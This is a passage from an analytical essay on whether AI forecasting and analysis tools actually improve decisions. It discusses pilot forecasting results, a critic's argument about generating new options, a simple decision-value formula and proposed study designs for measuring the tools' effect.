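| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who worked through the question with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

On average, the 42 people with AI scored 13.6, barely better than those without it and far worse than the models alone. The people who used AI to check a guess did worse than a coin toss. Ming sorted people into these groups after seeing how they worked, and two of the groups have only nine members, so the pilot doesn't show that anyone could reach 3.8 by copying the best group's habits. The results fit the larger reviews, in which adding a person to a stronger AI system often made the result worse.

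In both trials, people earned money for taking part or for being accurate, but nobody had to act on a forecast.

### From a good forecast to a good choice

One critic responded to Gooen's case for AI systems that forecast and analyse by arguing that effective decisions require much more than analysis. Somebody first has to turn the available options into questions, such as "If we do this, how likely is that?" The answers then have to be accurate and reach the people in charge while the choice is still open. The critic doubted that language models could manage this for decisions that need ethical, political or creative judgement.

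The critic gave the example of an agreement that the United States had failed for two decades to get another government to sign. A forecaster at that point might have put the chance of success within a year at 10%. Then a new ambassador met every member of the country's parliament and told them that the United States would owe them a favor if they supported the agreement publicly. The government signed it a year later.

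The 10% forecast could have been reasonable, since it described what would happen if nobody tried anything new. Suppose the best of the known strategies had a 10% chance of working and the ambassador's new one had a 40% chance. Even perfect forecasts of the known strategies could not have raised the chance of success above 10%, but thinking of the new strategy would have raised it to 40%.

Gooen answered that people also find such questions hard, that models can suggest ideas as well as assess them, and that much strategic work is more routine than the ambassador's. This reply is fair for decisions with a fixed list of options, such as which grant applications to fund. The critic's point is stronger for diplomacy or AI policy, where the most valuable step may be to think of an option that isn't on the list. The critic suggested testing this by collecting options from both models and people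 and comparing how well they do.

For both kinds of decision, analysis helps only if it reaches decision-makers in time. If the foundation's board reads the tool's analysis before only one decision in five, the average decision value falls from $200,000 to $40,000, however good the analysis is.

### When a low price is reason enough

Supporters can reply that tools this cheap don't need strong evidence. Schoenegger and colleagues make a version of this argument when they note that an AI assistant costs far less than a human one. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), which tested AI forecasts of 3,068 experimental results, argues that decision-makers often have no randomised trial to rely on. In that case, an AI forecast only has to be better than a human one to be useful.

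The tools seem to be worth their cost. The carefully checked evidence summary in the earlier example cost $51. If the foundation has $1 million at stake, the summary pays for itself if it raises the chance of the right choice by about 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. No practical experiment could detect such a small effect, so a foundation that insisted on proof that a tool improves decisions would turn down many tools worth having.

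But this assumes that the tool does more good than harm. Let *c* be the share of decisions that the tool changes, *r* the share of those changes that are improvements, and *D* the difference in value between the right choice and the wrong one. Then

decision value = *c* × (2*r* − 1) × *D*

If the tool changes 10% of the foundation's decisions and 60% of the changes are improvements, it adds $20,000 per decision. If only 45% are improvements, it loses $10,000 per decision, and lowering the tool's price would barely reduce that loss. If a bad change loses five times as much as a good change gains, the tool adds value only if more than five in six changes are improvements.

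An AI tool's low price is a good reason to use it when the tool is unlikely to make a decision worse. For example, a team can use one to search for studies it has missed, because the team can read each study and ignore the irrelevant ones. Low price is also a good reason when people would otherwise be close to guessing, or when they can notice a mistake and easily reverse it. It is not a good enough reason when a wrong analysis could do irreversible damage, such as by leading a developer to release a dangerous model.

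Inexpensive analysis also takes time to read. A memo that costs 50 cents to generate takes five hours in total if ten board members each spend half an hour reading it.

### Studies that could give better answers

The most direct way to test this is to give teams access to a tool at random. METR's experience suggests that people will resist giving up AI altogether, but a department could introduce a new tool in stages, using a lottery to decide which teams get it in January and which in July. Researchers would also need to record how much each team used it, since many people in the social science trial changed their habits very little when offered access.

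Researchers could have experts grade the decisions instead of waiting years for outcomes. The experts would see what the team knew at the time and the reasons it gave, but not whether it had used AI or how the decision turned out. Ming warns that fluent AI writing can sway expert graders, so the researchers could first have every memo rewritten in the same plain format. The social science trial used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade papers. This is much cheaper than using experts, but a model may favour work that a similar model helped to write. Human experts could grade a sample to check for this.

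Researchers could learn more by recording when officials change their minds. Each official would write down a choice before and after seeing the tool's analysis. If the two choices differed, experts would compare them without knowing which came first.

This method needs far fewer decisions because it excludes the ones that the tool didn't affect. Suppose a tool changes 10% of decisions and three quarters of the changes are improvements. The share of good decisions rises by 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 5 percentage points. Detecting an increase of that size by comparing two groups would take about 3,120 decisions. To show that most of the changes are improvements, researchers would need about 30 changed decisions, or roughly 300 decisions in total.

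Some officials would change their minds on a second look even without the tool, so a random half should reread the original file instead of seeing the tool's analysis. The study would then need more decisions. Writing down a first choice may also make people more reluctant to abandon it, and experts can share the officials' blind spots. Still, a grant programme with several hundred applications a year could run such a study within a year or two. If the officials hardly ever changed their minds, the study would also show that the tool had almost no value for their decisions, however accurate it was.
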